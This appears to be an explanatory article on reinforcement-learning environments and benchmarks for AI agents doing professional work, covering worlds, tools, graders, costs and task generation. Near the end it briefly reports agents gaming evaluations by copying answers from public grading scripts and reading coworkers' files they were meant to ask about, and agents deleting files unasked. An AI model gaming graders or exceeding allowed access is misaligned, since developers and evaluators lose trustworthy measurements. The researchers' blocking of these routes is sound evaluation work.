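# Reinforcement-learning environments for AI agents doing professional work, and their use as tests

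## What an agent environment is and what it is used for

An agent environment is a simulated workplace for an AI model. It contains files and applications, tasks that involve using them, and an automatic grader that scores the result. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps. It calls a software function (a tool), reads the output, and chooses the next call. AI companies train models in these environments by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training software adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. They also test models there by counting the tasks a model gets right.

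The first environments covered mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. OpenAI trained its o1 model on such problems, as Barber and Denain recount in a January 2026 newsletter article for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Laboratories have since added office work involving expense reports, spreadsheets, slide decks and customer records.

### One task, from request to grade

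*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents 480 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote for the data company Mercor. One short task begins, "Reply back to me with the P/E ratio for KVUE". KVUE is the stock symbol of Kenvue, which makes consumer health products. The P/E (price-to-earnings) ratio is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share.

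The request also specifies both inputs. The price must come from a valuation spreadsheet in the project files, so an agent that uses Kenvue's market price from memory will get the wrong answer. The spreadsheet is a discounted cash flow model, which estimates what a share is worth from the cash the company is expected to generate. The profit figure must come from annual accounts dated December 23, 2025, and must be diluted earnings per share, which allows for shares the company may have to issue later. The answer needs two decimal places.

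In one possible attempt, the agent starts with only a to-do list and tools for finding and switching on other tools. It switches on the file and spreadsheet tools, lists the folder, finds the valuation workbook and reads its tabs until it reaches the implied share price. Then it opens the annual accounts and looks up diluted earnings per share. Suppose the share price is $27.30 and the earnings per share are $0.75 (both invented figures). The agent divides them with a code tool, gets 36.40, and submits that answer through a tool that ends the attempt. It cannot ask anyone for clarification or search the web, and an attempt that runs past 250 steps counts as a failure.

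The workplace's state consists of its files, mailbox, calendar and other contents, which tool calls can change. The Kenvue task requires hardly any change to the state because its deliverable, or work product, is a message, as it is in 422 of the 480 tasks. In the other 58, the agent has to create or edit a spreadsheet, document or presentation. If the banker had asked for the ratio in a new cell of the workbook, the deliverable would have been the saved workbook.

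In the last step, grading, Mercor's software compares the workplace before and after the attempt. A second language model, the judge, then receives the request, the agent's output, a log of the changes and one criterion, such as whether the answer gives the correct ratio. It returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. The judge does not receive the steps the agent took, so it would pass an agent that got the right number by luck after reading the wrong cells, and would give no credit for finding the right cells if the agent then made a mistake in the division.

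### Worlds, tasks, rewards and two kinds of harness

The project folder and its applications form a *world*, a coherent workplace that supports many tasks. APEX-Agents has 33 worlds, each with 8 to 20 tasks and an average of 166 files. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, uses a similar division into worlds, apps and tasks in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. A *task* consists of a request, a starting state and a grader. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*, and its step-by-step record is a *trajectory*.

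The *grader* turns a finished rollout into a score. For the Kenvue task, it is a judge model that checks the output against a *rubric*, a list of criteria; for a programming task, it is more often a test script. In training, the score supplies the *reward*, the number that the training software tries to increase. The same rubric can be scored in different ways. The APEX-Agents leaderboard gives credit only when an output meets every criterion, on the grounds that a client cannot use a half-finished job. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the percentage of criteria met can be more informative for training, because it rewards partial progress. The two scores are the same on the 92 tasks that have only one criterion.

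People use "harness" for two different pieces of software. The *agent harness* surrounds the model. In APEX-Agents it includes the standing instructions ("You cannot ask for help or further clarification"), the tool-switching arrangement, and a routine that summarises the earlier conversation once it fills 70% of the model's working memory. The *evaluation harness* loads the tasks, runs an agent on each, sends the results to the grader and records the scores. In Mercor's setup instructions for version 1.1 of the benchmark, the user first installs an evaluation harness called Harbor and then downloads the agent software from a separate repository.

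A better agent harness can raise a score while the model stays the same, so a score reflects both the model and the agent harness. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public exchange for environments, counts the agent harness as part of the environment because it determines how the model interacts with everything else.

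### The formal picture

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning environment dates from long before language models. At each moment the environment is in a state *s*, and the agent takes an action *a*. The transition rule, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability that the environment then moves to a new state *s′*. The starting state is drawn from a probability distribution, and a reward function R assigns a number to what happens. In the Kenvue task, the starting state is the untouched project folder, an action is a tool call, the transition rule is the behaviour of the spreadsheet and file software, and R is 1 for the correct ratio and 0 for anything else. The agent sees only what its tools return, not the full state.

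Write π for the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, and τ for a trajectory. The quantity of interest is the expected reward:

J(π) = E[R(τ)], averaged over tasks and over rollouts that follow π.

Training changes π to increase J, while testing estimates J from a sample of rollouts without changing π. When rewards are 0 or 1, J is pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt at a randomly chosen task.

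In classical usage, the environment includes the transition rule, the reward function and the distribution of starting states, and a task is one particular starting state. Current usage divides environment and task differently. Barber and Denain describe an environment as the available actions plus the surroundings that determine their effects, while each task has its own request and grader. This usage is not standard either. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, but in programming one environment often contains a single task. Some people call each such package an environment, while others reserve the word for the collection. A supplier's "thousand environments" could therefore be a thousand simulated workplaces or a thousand bug-fixing tasks.

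### Three uses of the same environment

Suppose an agent attempts the Kenvue task eight times, the number of runs Vidgen and colleagues gave each agent, and returns the right ratio in three. As a test, this gives a pass rate of 3 in 8 on that task. For reinforcement learning, the training software compares the eight attempts and makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful ones. The third use is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer discards the five failures and trains a model, often a smaller and cheaper one, to reproduce the three successes step by step.

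Imitation can work from a single good trajectory, but reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores, because identical scores give no basis for favouring one attempt over another. It also needs a grader that the developer can trust over many thousands of attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders tend to favour imitation because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to run. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that laboratories also reuse trajectories from earlier runs in other stages of training.

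Brown defines an evaluation as an environment "used for measuring performance but not training on". By this definition, an environment is a test because its users decide to keep it out of training, not because of its files, tools or grader. They can reverse that decision or apply it carelessly. Mercor (2026), for example, trained two openly available Qwen models on 1,928 tasks in the style of the APEX-Agents benchmark and kept the benchmark itself for measurement.

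Most of the demand for environments seems to be for training. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment startups, newer AI laboratories and leading ones. One startup employee estimated that the firm received perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for reinforcement learning as for benchmarks. This is one person's guess about one firm's orders, and sellers often do not know how customers use the product. Higher demand for training is still plausible, because a laboratory can run the same test on every new model, while a training task loses its value once the model reliably solves it.

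Many training tasks are modeled on tests. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes a real software project with a known bug and checks whether the agent's repair makes the failing tests pass. Any public project with a recorded repair and a test suite can supply more tasks of this kind, and Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline, SWE-rebench, that filtered 450,000 proposed code changes down to 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the same sort of source. For web agents, OpenAI bought replicas of hundreds of websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent. Tests of office work are also leading to training tasks. The startup Halluminate tested seven models on 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, where the best average score was 51%, and it builds training environments around such failures, according to Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises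 $30 Million*. In 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, He Yunzhong, who works on training and evaluation at the data company Scale AI, says that data that improves a skill will always be somewhat related to the test of that skill, but that a supplier who produces large amounts of near-copies is only raising the score.

### Who builds environments, and what they cost

Specialist startups are the most numerous suppliers. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. One of them, Bespoke Labs, builds imitation companies complete with code, support tickets, email and chat threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, now sell environments too. Their advantage is that they can quickly put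 many bankers or lawyers on a project. Laboratories also build their own environments, partly to avoid the suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software firms are well placed to be a fourth group, since they know their own products best. Barber and Denain think it likely that some already help laboratories build environments under partnership deals with private terms.

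The business has grown since those interviews, though most published totals cover more than environments. Halluminate, which has nine employees, told Shao that its annualized revenue had reached the mid-eight figures and that four of the five leading American developers of closed models were customers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to a report in The Information cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The $614 million includes revenue from expert labelling and evaluation. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, describes model training and evaluation as one business with a shared pool of experts.

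Estimates of what buyers spend on environments alone are much less reliable. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, with three- to fivefold growth likely into 2026. Wing is an investor in Bespoke Labs and has no obvious reason to understate the market, so the billion-dollar figure probably reflects an ambition rather than actual spending. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that China's six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, which again covers data work of every kind.

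The January 2026 interviews remain the most useful guide to unit prices. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, with rare cases near $20,000 for very complex software engineering. At the usual range, a set the size of APEX-Agents would cost between $96,000 and $960,000, excluding the cost of the worlds. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders independently said that customers pay four to five times the ordinary price for exclusive rights, which assure them that competitors are not training on the same material.

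Later prices are scarce, and the ones from China are for recorded trajectories, not environments. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $150 to $450) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a work session with every operation recorded. A model can learn from these records, but they include no grader and no workplace in which it could try again.

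The simulated applications vary most in price. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the chat application Slack. The cheaper replicas have a poor reputation. A researcher at one laboratory complained that most builders have an AI model throw together a buggy website, and that the market is full of unusable environments.

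## Building the simulated workplace: files, applications and tools

Besides replicas of applications, a simulated workplace needs a project for the agent to work on, the files and messages that people on such a project would have left behind, and software that records every change the agent makes. For APEX-Agents, Mercor's experts started by acting out whole client projects and kept what they produced. Other builders start with a database or a list of jobs the agent should be able to do.

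### Scenario, roles and files

Before building their worlds, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they divide their working time. Core professional work took up 47% of it. The largest part of that work was financial modelling for the analysts, data analysis for the consultants and research for the lawyers. The answers guided the choice of projects and tasks.

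Each world begins with a scenario that experts based on their own past work. It describes the advisers, the customer, what the customer wants, and any constraints. In one scenario, a team from NorthPoint Strategy Partners plans a five-year international expansion for a company called PureLife Wellness. Every organisation is invented in 22 of the 33 worlds. Nine worlds place real companies in invented situations, and two mix real and invented companies.

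The experts then took roles such as partner, associate or analyst, with one playing the customer, and carried out the project over 5 to 10 days. They exchanged emails, did research, decided what they would deliver, and revised spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. According to *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026), the teams worked in Google Workspace, and the file-storage company Box helped define what a real company's file system looks like. The material left at the end became the world. The method is slow, but it gives the files a common history. An assumption in a spreadsheet may come from an email the customer sent three days earlier. Someone inventing the documents one at a time would have to plan every such link.

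Language models can help write the documents for a simulated workplace. In a demonstration on Sequoia Capital's site, models did much of the work of filling a data room (the shared folder of documents for a legal or financial matter) about the liabilities of two oil companies. Software then displayed the documents in copies of the Google Workspace applications.

Surge AI built its Corecraft environment around records instead of documents. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional retailer of PC parts, where the agent works in customer support. The shop has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, support tickets, warranty policies, promotions and stock levels. To answer one customer's question, the agent may need to look up an order, the product, the rules on which parts fit together, the warranty and a current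 promotion. Mehta and colleagues added records to make tasks harder or more varied, rather than to make the database as large as possible.

Developers can also use public data to fill a simulated world, as Microsoft Research partly did for the set of web applications described in *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The lodging site has about 3,700 real rental listings, and the forum has 2.55 million comments from a public collection. The team had no such collection of company email, bank accounts or health records, so it used software to generate them under rules meant to keep them consistent.

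### Applications and tools

The agent reaches all this material through tools. Every APEX-Agents world has 63 tools across nine applications (calendar, chat, code execution, documents, file system, mail, PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations). Two of the banking worlds also have services for company filings and market data, which add another 187 tools. Corecraft has 23 tools. Some, such as "searchOrders", search the records, and others, such as "processReturn", change them. A few run checks, such as "validateBuildCompatibility", which tests whether the parts of a computer are compatible.

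Both environments offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling tools, so builders do not have to write new connecting code for each agent. Both also run in containers, isolated packages of software that behave the same way on any machine.

In Mercor's first runs, agents worked mostly with files. Over 30,720 attempts, they ran code about 256,000 times, listed files 164,000 times and read spreadsheet tabs 127,000 times. None of the ten most used tools was for mail, chat or the calendar, perhaps because few tasks depend on correspondence or because the agents neglected it.

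Vidgen and colleagues turned off web search to keep results repeatable, because live pages change and two agents attempting the same task a month apart might find different facts. The world therefore has to contain every file a task needs, and the agent never has to find an outside source and decide whether to trust it, which is a large part of some of these jobs. The current version, Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, has 240 tasks in 31 worlds and still excludes web search. It also fixes the exact software image for each world, so that all users run the same one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that they revised the tools and environments because models had developed new ways to solve the tasks.

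### Starting state, separate copies and reset

A task's starting state can include more than the shared world. In APEX-Agents 1.1, for example, 63 of the 240 tasks come with input files. Calendar Gym, Turing's imitation of Google Calendar, starts from a database of users, calendars and permissions. According to Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* documentation, a builder can supply a different database for each scenario, along with an access token that identifies the user the agent acts for. The starting state also includes the date. Pandya and colleagues keep it fixed, because otherwise a request to book "next Tuesday" would refer to a different date each week.

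Once the agent starts work, each change it makes has to show in the next call. If a Corecraft agent processes a return, then looks up the order and finds it still marked as delivered, with no return, it may process the return again or conclude that the tool is broken. Corecraft avoids this by keeping orders, tickets and stock levels current within the container throughout an attempt. Pandya and colleagues extend the requirement to what other people see, so a sent message has to appear for its recipient and a cancelled meeting has to disappear from both calendars. An agent that cannot see the effects of its actions cannot check its own work, and training would give it little reason to try.

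Each attempt also needs its own copy of the world. When Surge AI trained a model in Corecraft, it ran 16 attempts at each task, each in a separate container. If the 16 agents had shared one shop on a task that involved cancelling an order, the first to cancel it would have changed the task for the other 15, and comparing their scores would have meant little. Attempts run one after another can also interfere with each other. In 36 of Mercor's 30,720 attempts (0.12%), the agent deleted files, although no task asked for a deletion. In a shared folder, those files would have been missing from every later attempt.

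Builders make the copies in various ways. Calendar Gym gives each session its own database file. According to Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), this allows 100 agents to work at once, and the builder can restore the original contents between runs. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 1,756 tasks that run on six business applications. Its software marks the tasks that are supposed to change something and restores the original snapshot only after those, not after tasks that only ask a question. Mercor's stray deletions suggest that this shortcut carries some risk, since an agent can alter a record while looking for an answer.

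Copying the database may not be enough to keep simultaneous sessions separate. OpenEnv, a shared toolkit that Calendar Gym runs on, allows one session at a time by default. Hugging Face's *Core API* documentation advises builders to lift that limit only if sessions have their own working folders, share no data that can change, and rely on outside services that can handle several users at once.

### Deliberate mess

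Surge AI built some of the untidiness of real company data into Corecraft. Timestamps conflict, records have gaps, and some requests are edge cases under company policy. The search tools also return a limited number of results with no notice that more exist.

In one task, the agent had to find all November orders for a product, using a search tool that returns at most ten results per call. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had set the limit in its own request, so it could have noticed the cut-off. It received exactly ten orders, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the full list. Nothing marked the result as incomplete, but getting exactly ten orders, with none from the first 17 days of the month, strongly suggested that some were missing. A second search for the earlier dates would have shown whether any were. Mehta and colleagues saw the same mistake in several leading models.

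They also describe two failures of search strategy. In one task, a customer had a problem with a monitor, and GPT-5.2 searched the help articles for monitors in general without finding the right article. Few models first looked up the order to see which monitor the customer had bought. In another task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 priced a computer by adding up its parts and never checked whether the shop sold the same machine ready-built for less. Newer models have replaced both models, so these examples are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents can make than of how often they make them now.

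A search tool with silent limits can be a reasonable part of the environment, because plenty of office software cuts off long lists and the agent here could still have found the missing orders. If the orders had been out of reach, there would be a strong objection that the tool was badly designed and that the agent was learning one shop's quirks. ToolGym goes further and adds faults on purpose, using a controller, described in its documentation, that produces timeouts, rate limits and temporary outages. Mercor, however, warns that attempts that fail because of accidental faults in unreliable infrastructure bias the reward, and that a model will spend part of its training learning to work around quirks in the agent harness.

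Agents also have difficulty when a request describes an item without giving its identifier. Turing tested the request "Grant Alice access to Bob's project calendar" in a world where Bob has several calendars. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request included the calendar's exact identifier, but only 41% of the time when it gave just a description. Some took the first calendar that seemed to match, some looked up the same one repeatedly, and some made up an identifier. OpenEnv's maintainers repeat the result in *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) as roughly 90% against 40% for tasks in general. But Turing's own account gives the figures for a single scenario and does not name the model or the number of attempts.

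The direction of the result is still believable. Colleagues refer to things by description. In the Kenvue request, for example, the agent has to find the workbook from the words "the DCF model". An agent can choose the right tool and still get such details wrong. Turing examined 500 failed tool calls and found that 51% used the right tool with wrong arguments, such as the role "admin" when the software's term is "owner", while only 23% involved the wrong tool.

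### Ways of acting

An agent can operate the same workplace in several ways. For the Kenvue task, an agent with named tools calls a function that reads one spreadsheet tab. An agent at a command line writes a short program that opens the workbook and prints the cell. In a browser, an agent can choose what to click from a text list of the page's buttons and fields. An agent that works from screenshots has to find the button in an image of the screen. EntWorld supports both text and images, with actions such as click, type and scroll. One founder told Barber and Denain that some business software has no programming interface an agent could use, so the agent has to work through the screen.

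*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared named tools with Bash, a widely used command-line program. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were given the same tasks through five interfaces. The first offered only named tools, the second only the command line, and the third both. The fourth offered a command line and a permanent folder where the agent could save programs for later tasks. The fifth, programmatic tool calling, let the agent write programs that could do nothing except call the named tools.

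The tasks came from APEX-Agents (all 480) and TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 174 tasks. The table gives average scores in percent, including partial credit.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named tools only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Command line only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
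| Command line and named tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Command line with saved programs | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| Programs limited to named tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |

In the pooled results for the two models, agents with only a command line scored 24.6 points higher than agents with named tools on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Giving agents named tools or saved programs as well as the command line made no detectable difference to their scores.

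The likely reason is that one program can replace many calls. An agent can search every workbook in a folder for "diluted EPS" in a single step, while named tools might require a call for each tab. On APEX-Agents, the median number of calls per task fell from 13 with named tools to 7.5 with the command line, and the typical command was 12 lines long. But programs limited to named tools can also combine calls, and they did no better than direct calls on APEX-Agents. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from being able to run any code.

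The larger gap, 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany, may partly reflect missing tools. That benchmark has no named tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, which cannot do everything that a command line can. APEX-Agents came with its own tools, and the gain there was much smaller. In corporate law, all five interfaces scored close together. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. For example, the June 2026 version of APEX-Agents used in this experiment had 20 named tools where the original had 63, because most applications now had one tool for all their actions and another that described its format.

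Agents got no more than 30% of the APEX-Agents tasks fully right with any interface. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now scores 82.4% on Mercor's leaderboard, but the leaderboard runs use more reasoning effort and a later version of the environment. The experiment gives evidence about the interfaces but doesn't measure how well agents currently perform.

A command line also gives agents more ways to cheat. While developing the experiment, Mak and colleagues found agents copying answers from grading scripts in TheAgentCompany's public code repository, so they blocked access to the repository before the runs they report. They recommend the command line if a company can isolate the agent's code from everything else, and programs limited to named tools if security rules require a fixed list of actions. They did not test browsers or screenshots.

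### Simulated customers and colleagues

An agent in an APEX-Agents world gets a single request and works without the experts who played partners and customers. Barber and Denain report that most benchmarks also use single requests, but that interest is growing in training environments where the agent and a user exchange several messages.

A second language model usually plays the people the agent talks to in these environments. TheAgentCompany has 17 simulated coworkers whom the agent can message in a chat application. In one task, the agent screens job applications from a file store, but the hiring requirements are in the chat. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation describes a similar setup with a simulated user, where the software afterwards evaluates both the agent's replies and the records it changed.

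The simulated coworkers can malfunction too. Mak and colleagues, who used GPT-5 for all 17 coworkers, found that they missed messages, ended conversations while the agent was waiting for a reply, and carried memories over from earlier tasks. An agent could therefore ask the right person the right question and still fail. The researchers changed the software so that coworkers picked up missed messages on their next turn, kept conversations open while a reply was due, and started each task with their memory cleared. They also had to encrypt the coworkers' files, because some agents with a command line had read the files instead of asking the coworkers.

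Even a reliable simulated coworker adds some randomness to the results. Two agents that start from identical copies of a world may get differently worded answers to the same question, and this may account for part of the difference between their scores.

### Careless copies

The buggy replicas that Barber and Denain's interviewee complained about often come from copying only what a visitor sees. Kourabi and Patel describe companies that hire developers abroad to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. A page that looks convincing may have very little working software behind it. Pandya and colleagues judge a copy by whether an agent can complete each intended job from start to finish. By that standard, a copy may leave out any feature that no task requires, but a booking site is inadequate if the agent cannot set the number of guests, however many pages the site has.

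One defect reported from practice is a guest counter on a booking site that people can set easily but some agents cannot operate. Human testers can easily miss the problem. An agent that cannot operate the counter leaves the default number in place and fails every booking task that depends on the number of guests. This fault makes the model look weaker than it is in a test, and it can do more harm in training, where the model may learn to avoid a feature that works on real sites.

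Pandya and colleagues also trained models in shallow and deep worlds and tested them on two live websites. The shallow worlds set short, self-contained tasks. In the deep worlds, an early action changed what the agent could do later. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the untrained model scored 80%, the shallow-trained model 75% and the deep-trained model 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the scores were 48%, 48% and 65%. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the five-point drop after shallow training on Allrecipes amounts to about two tasks and could easily be chance. The 17-point gain after deep training on Hugging Face is more persuasive, but the two sets of training examples were not matched one for one, and the tasks differed as well as the software.

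The same researchers report a larger effect from fixing the defects in one environment. The model they trained in it then scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. To prevent careless copying, they specify what each job requires of the pages and the database before any code is written. Software agents then operate the finished application and check each requirement. A world moves on to the next stage only if it meets at least 95% of the requirements and has no fault that would block its use.

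## Writing the tasks: experts, generated work and checks that a task can be done

A task can be faulty even when the workplace it is set in is sound. The Kenvue request works because it has only one right answer. Without the word "diluted", a careful analyst could defend two different ratios. The valuation workbook and the annual accounts both have to be in the project folder. The rubric has to contain the ratio calculated from those documents, and it should include no requirement that the banker did not ask for. Someone other than the author should also have completed the task, because authors know what they meant and easily overlook a missing number that would stop anyone else.

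Any of these faults lowers the score just as a weak agent does. In training, a task that nobody can pass wastes computing time, and a wrong rubric can reward the wrong answer. Builders get their tasks from professionals, who are expensive, or from language models, which can write thousands of tasks but may produce some that make no sense.

### Experts as authors

Mercor recruited 256 professionals with an average of 12.9 years' experience for APEX-Agents. They included former McKinsey consultants, bankers from Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, and corporate lawyers from companies such as Disney. Once a world was complete, they wrote tasks that used its files. For each task they also wrote a rubric and a "gold output", which is a reference answer in the required format, and graded the gold output by hand against the rubric. This check can reveal rubric requirements that the gold output doesn't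 meet, but not a mistake that the expert made in both.

The rubrics are short, averaging about four criteria and never exceeding ten, because the experts included only what was essential to the work. Banking tasks average just under three criteria. Many of them require a single number, such as an updated profit figure, which is correct only if the agent has correctly changed a chain of intermediate figures.

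Mercor then had experts do 96 of the benchmark's 480 tasks from scratch. These experts had neither written nor reviewed the tasks, and they found a minor problem with the request, the rubric or the descriptive data in 10% of them. Vidgen and colleagues corrected these problems and applied the corrections to the rest of the benchmark. Because the sample was small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 18%. All 96 tasks had already been through several rounds of review, so doing a task evidently reveals problems that careful reading misses. The corrections can fix faults that other tasks share, but a fault unique to one of the remaining 384 tasks could easily have survived.

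The fresh experts were also faster than estimated, taking 1.37 hours on average. The estimate for the same tasks was 1.70 hours, about 24% too high. Vidgen and colleagues give the overestimate as 0.45 hours, or 33%, but that fits the 1.82-hour estimate for the whole benchmark, not the one for the sample.

### Writing against particular models

While drafting a task, the experts could run it on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it after seeing the output. This is useful because a benchmark can't be used to compare models if they all pass its tasks, but it also means that the finished set partly reflects the failures of these three models.

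Some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose an author has 100 draft tasks, each of which a model passes half the time, and keeps only those it fails in a single trial. About 50 tasks remain, but the model would pass around 25 of them on the next run. Other failures come from weaknesses specific to the models used, which gives an advantage to rival models with different weaknesses. Every model fails a task with a wrong rubric, so the task looks difficult and is more likely to stay in the set than a sound one. Authors who write tasks to make models fail therefore have a particular need for a human check.

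The first APEX-Agents leaderboard is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The three models in the pool scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. Two models from the same companies but outside the pool scored higher, Gemini 3 Flash at 24.0% and GPT-5.2 at 23.0%. Flash's lead of more than five points over Gemini 3 Pro is surprising because Flash is the cheaper model, but its use of about eight times as many tokens could explain the lead. GPT-5.2 could have scored higher because it is a newer version of GPT-5. Grok 4, also outside the pool, scored only 15.2%.

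### Generating a task from real files

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, replaced the human author with a language model, GLM-5.2, and produced 20,000 tasks in 65 occupations. They write a unit of work as

W = (q, F, R), with F = F_real ∪ F_syn.

Here q is the request, F is the set of files and R is the rubric. Some of the files are real documents from the public web (F_real), and the model writes the others (F_syn).

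The model starts with an instruction to create a task for a given occupation and a description of the occupation's duties from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It searches the web for documents that someone in that occupation might use, downloads them and judges whether they could support a professional task. It also records which documents earlier tasks used, so that it does not reuse them. A public document seldom contains everything a job requires, so the model writes companion files, such as measurements, budgets or notes from a colleague. It then writes the request and the rubric.

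In one of the resulting tasks, a manufacturing manager wants a workbook from an engineer that compares three ways of guarding a metal-forming machine. Three of the task's twelve files are booklets from the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, and the others describe the production line. The rubric has 42 criteria. One requires the engineer to explain why a hinged guard cannot go ahead in its present position. The formula in the files requires about 34.8 inches between guard and hazard, but the layout allows only 14.5. Another criterion deducts five points if the workbook claims that the design complies with OSHA rules, which only a safety specialist should decide.

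Next, a separate agent attempts the work with only the request, the files and its tools. A model grades the result and attributes each criterion that did not get full marks to a problem with the agent, the task, the rubric or some combination of them. The software fixes the problems it traces to the task or the rubric, and a new attempt follows. These fixes may change the request, the companion files and the rubric, but never the real documents.

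An invented version of the Kenvue task illustrates the procedure. The annual accounts are the real document. The model wrote the valuation workbook but left out the number of shares, so nobody can work out a share price. The rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | First attempt | Cause of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁: gives a ratio of 36.40 | Gives no ratio | Task | Add the number of shares to the workbook |
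| r₂: uses diluted earnings of $0.75 a share | Uses basic earnings of $0.76 | Agent | None |
| r₃: compares the ratio with the industry average | Makes no comparison | Rubric | Delete the criterion, since the request does not mention it |

In the paper's notation, the defects are r₁ and r₃, and the repair step Φ turns the original work W₀ into W₁ = Φ(W₀; {r₁, r₃}). On the second attempt, the agent can work out the share price of $27.30, but it divides by $0.76 again and answers 35.92. It fails both remaining criteria. The grader attributes both failures to the agent, so the set of defects is empty and the software accepts the task.

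At that point, nobody has produced the right answer. Acceptance means that a model found no fault in the task, which doesn't prove that anyone can do it. Zhu and colleagues use this rule because rejecting every task that the agent failed would leave only work that GLM-5.2 can already do.

They report that of the roughly 42 criteria in a new task, an average of 1.66 fail because of the rubric and 0.92 because of the task, and that both numbers reach zero after three rounds. The rules guarantee the zero, because the software accepts a task only when no defects remain, and if the same criterion is still at fault after three rounds, it discards the task and builds a new one. The starting figures are more informative, because they suggest that a typical first draft contains two or three faults.

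The procedure can also miss errors in the rubric, because the grader looks for causes only where a criterion has failed, and GLM-5.2 both writes the tasks and attempts them. If the model misreads a table in the accounts the same way while writing the rubric and while doing the work, its wrong answer passes and the criterion isn't repaired.

### Other generators and what they check

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also generate requests with folders of documents. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) and Agent World Model, the system described in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), generate small applications, each with a database and tools that change it. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues,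 2026) generates the contents of an imaginary person's entire computer.

| Project | Output | Starting point | Main check on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkGenesis, Zhu and colleagues | 20,000 tasks | Real public files | An agent attempts the task, and a model finds the cause of each failed criterion |
| WorkFactory, Zeng and colleagues | 112,686 tasks | The intended deliverable | An agent attempts the task and reports obstacles |
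| Agent-R², Pan and colleagues | About 4,000 tasks | Descriptions of work in web text | A stronger model does the task, and a model grades the result |
| EnvScaler, Song and colleagues | 191 environments, about 7,000 scenarios | An application, then its data | Two models test the application's tools |
| Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | The tasks | Software runs the generated code and returns errors for correction |
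| Synthetic Computers, Ge and colleagues | 1,000 computers | A short description of a person | The model that sets the objectives aims for ones the person could reach |

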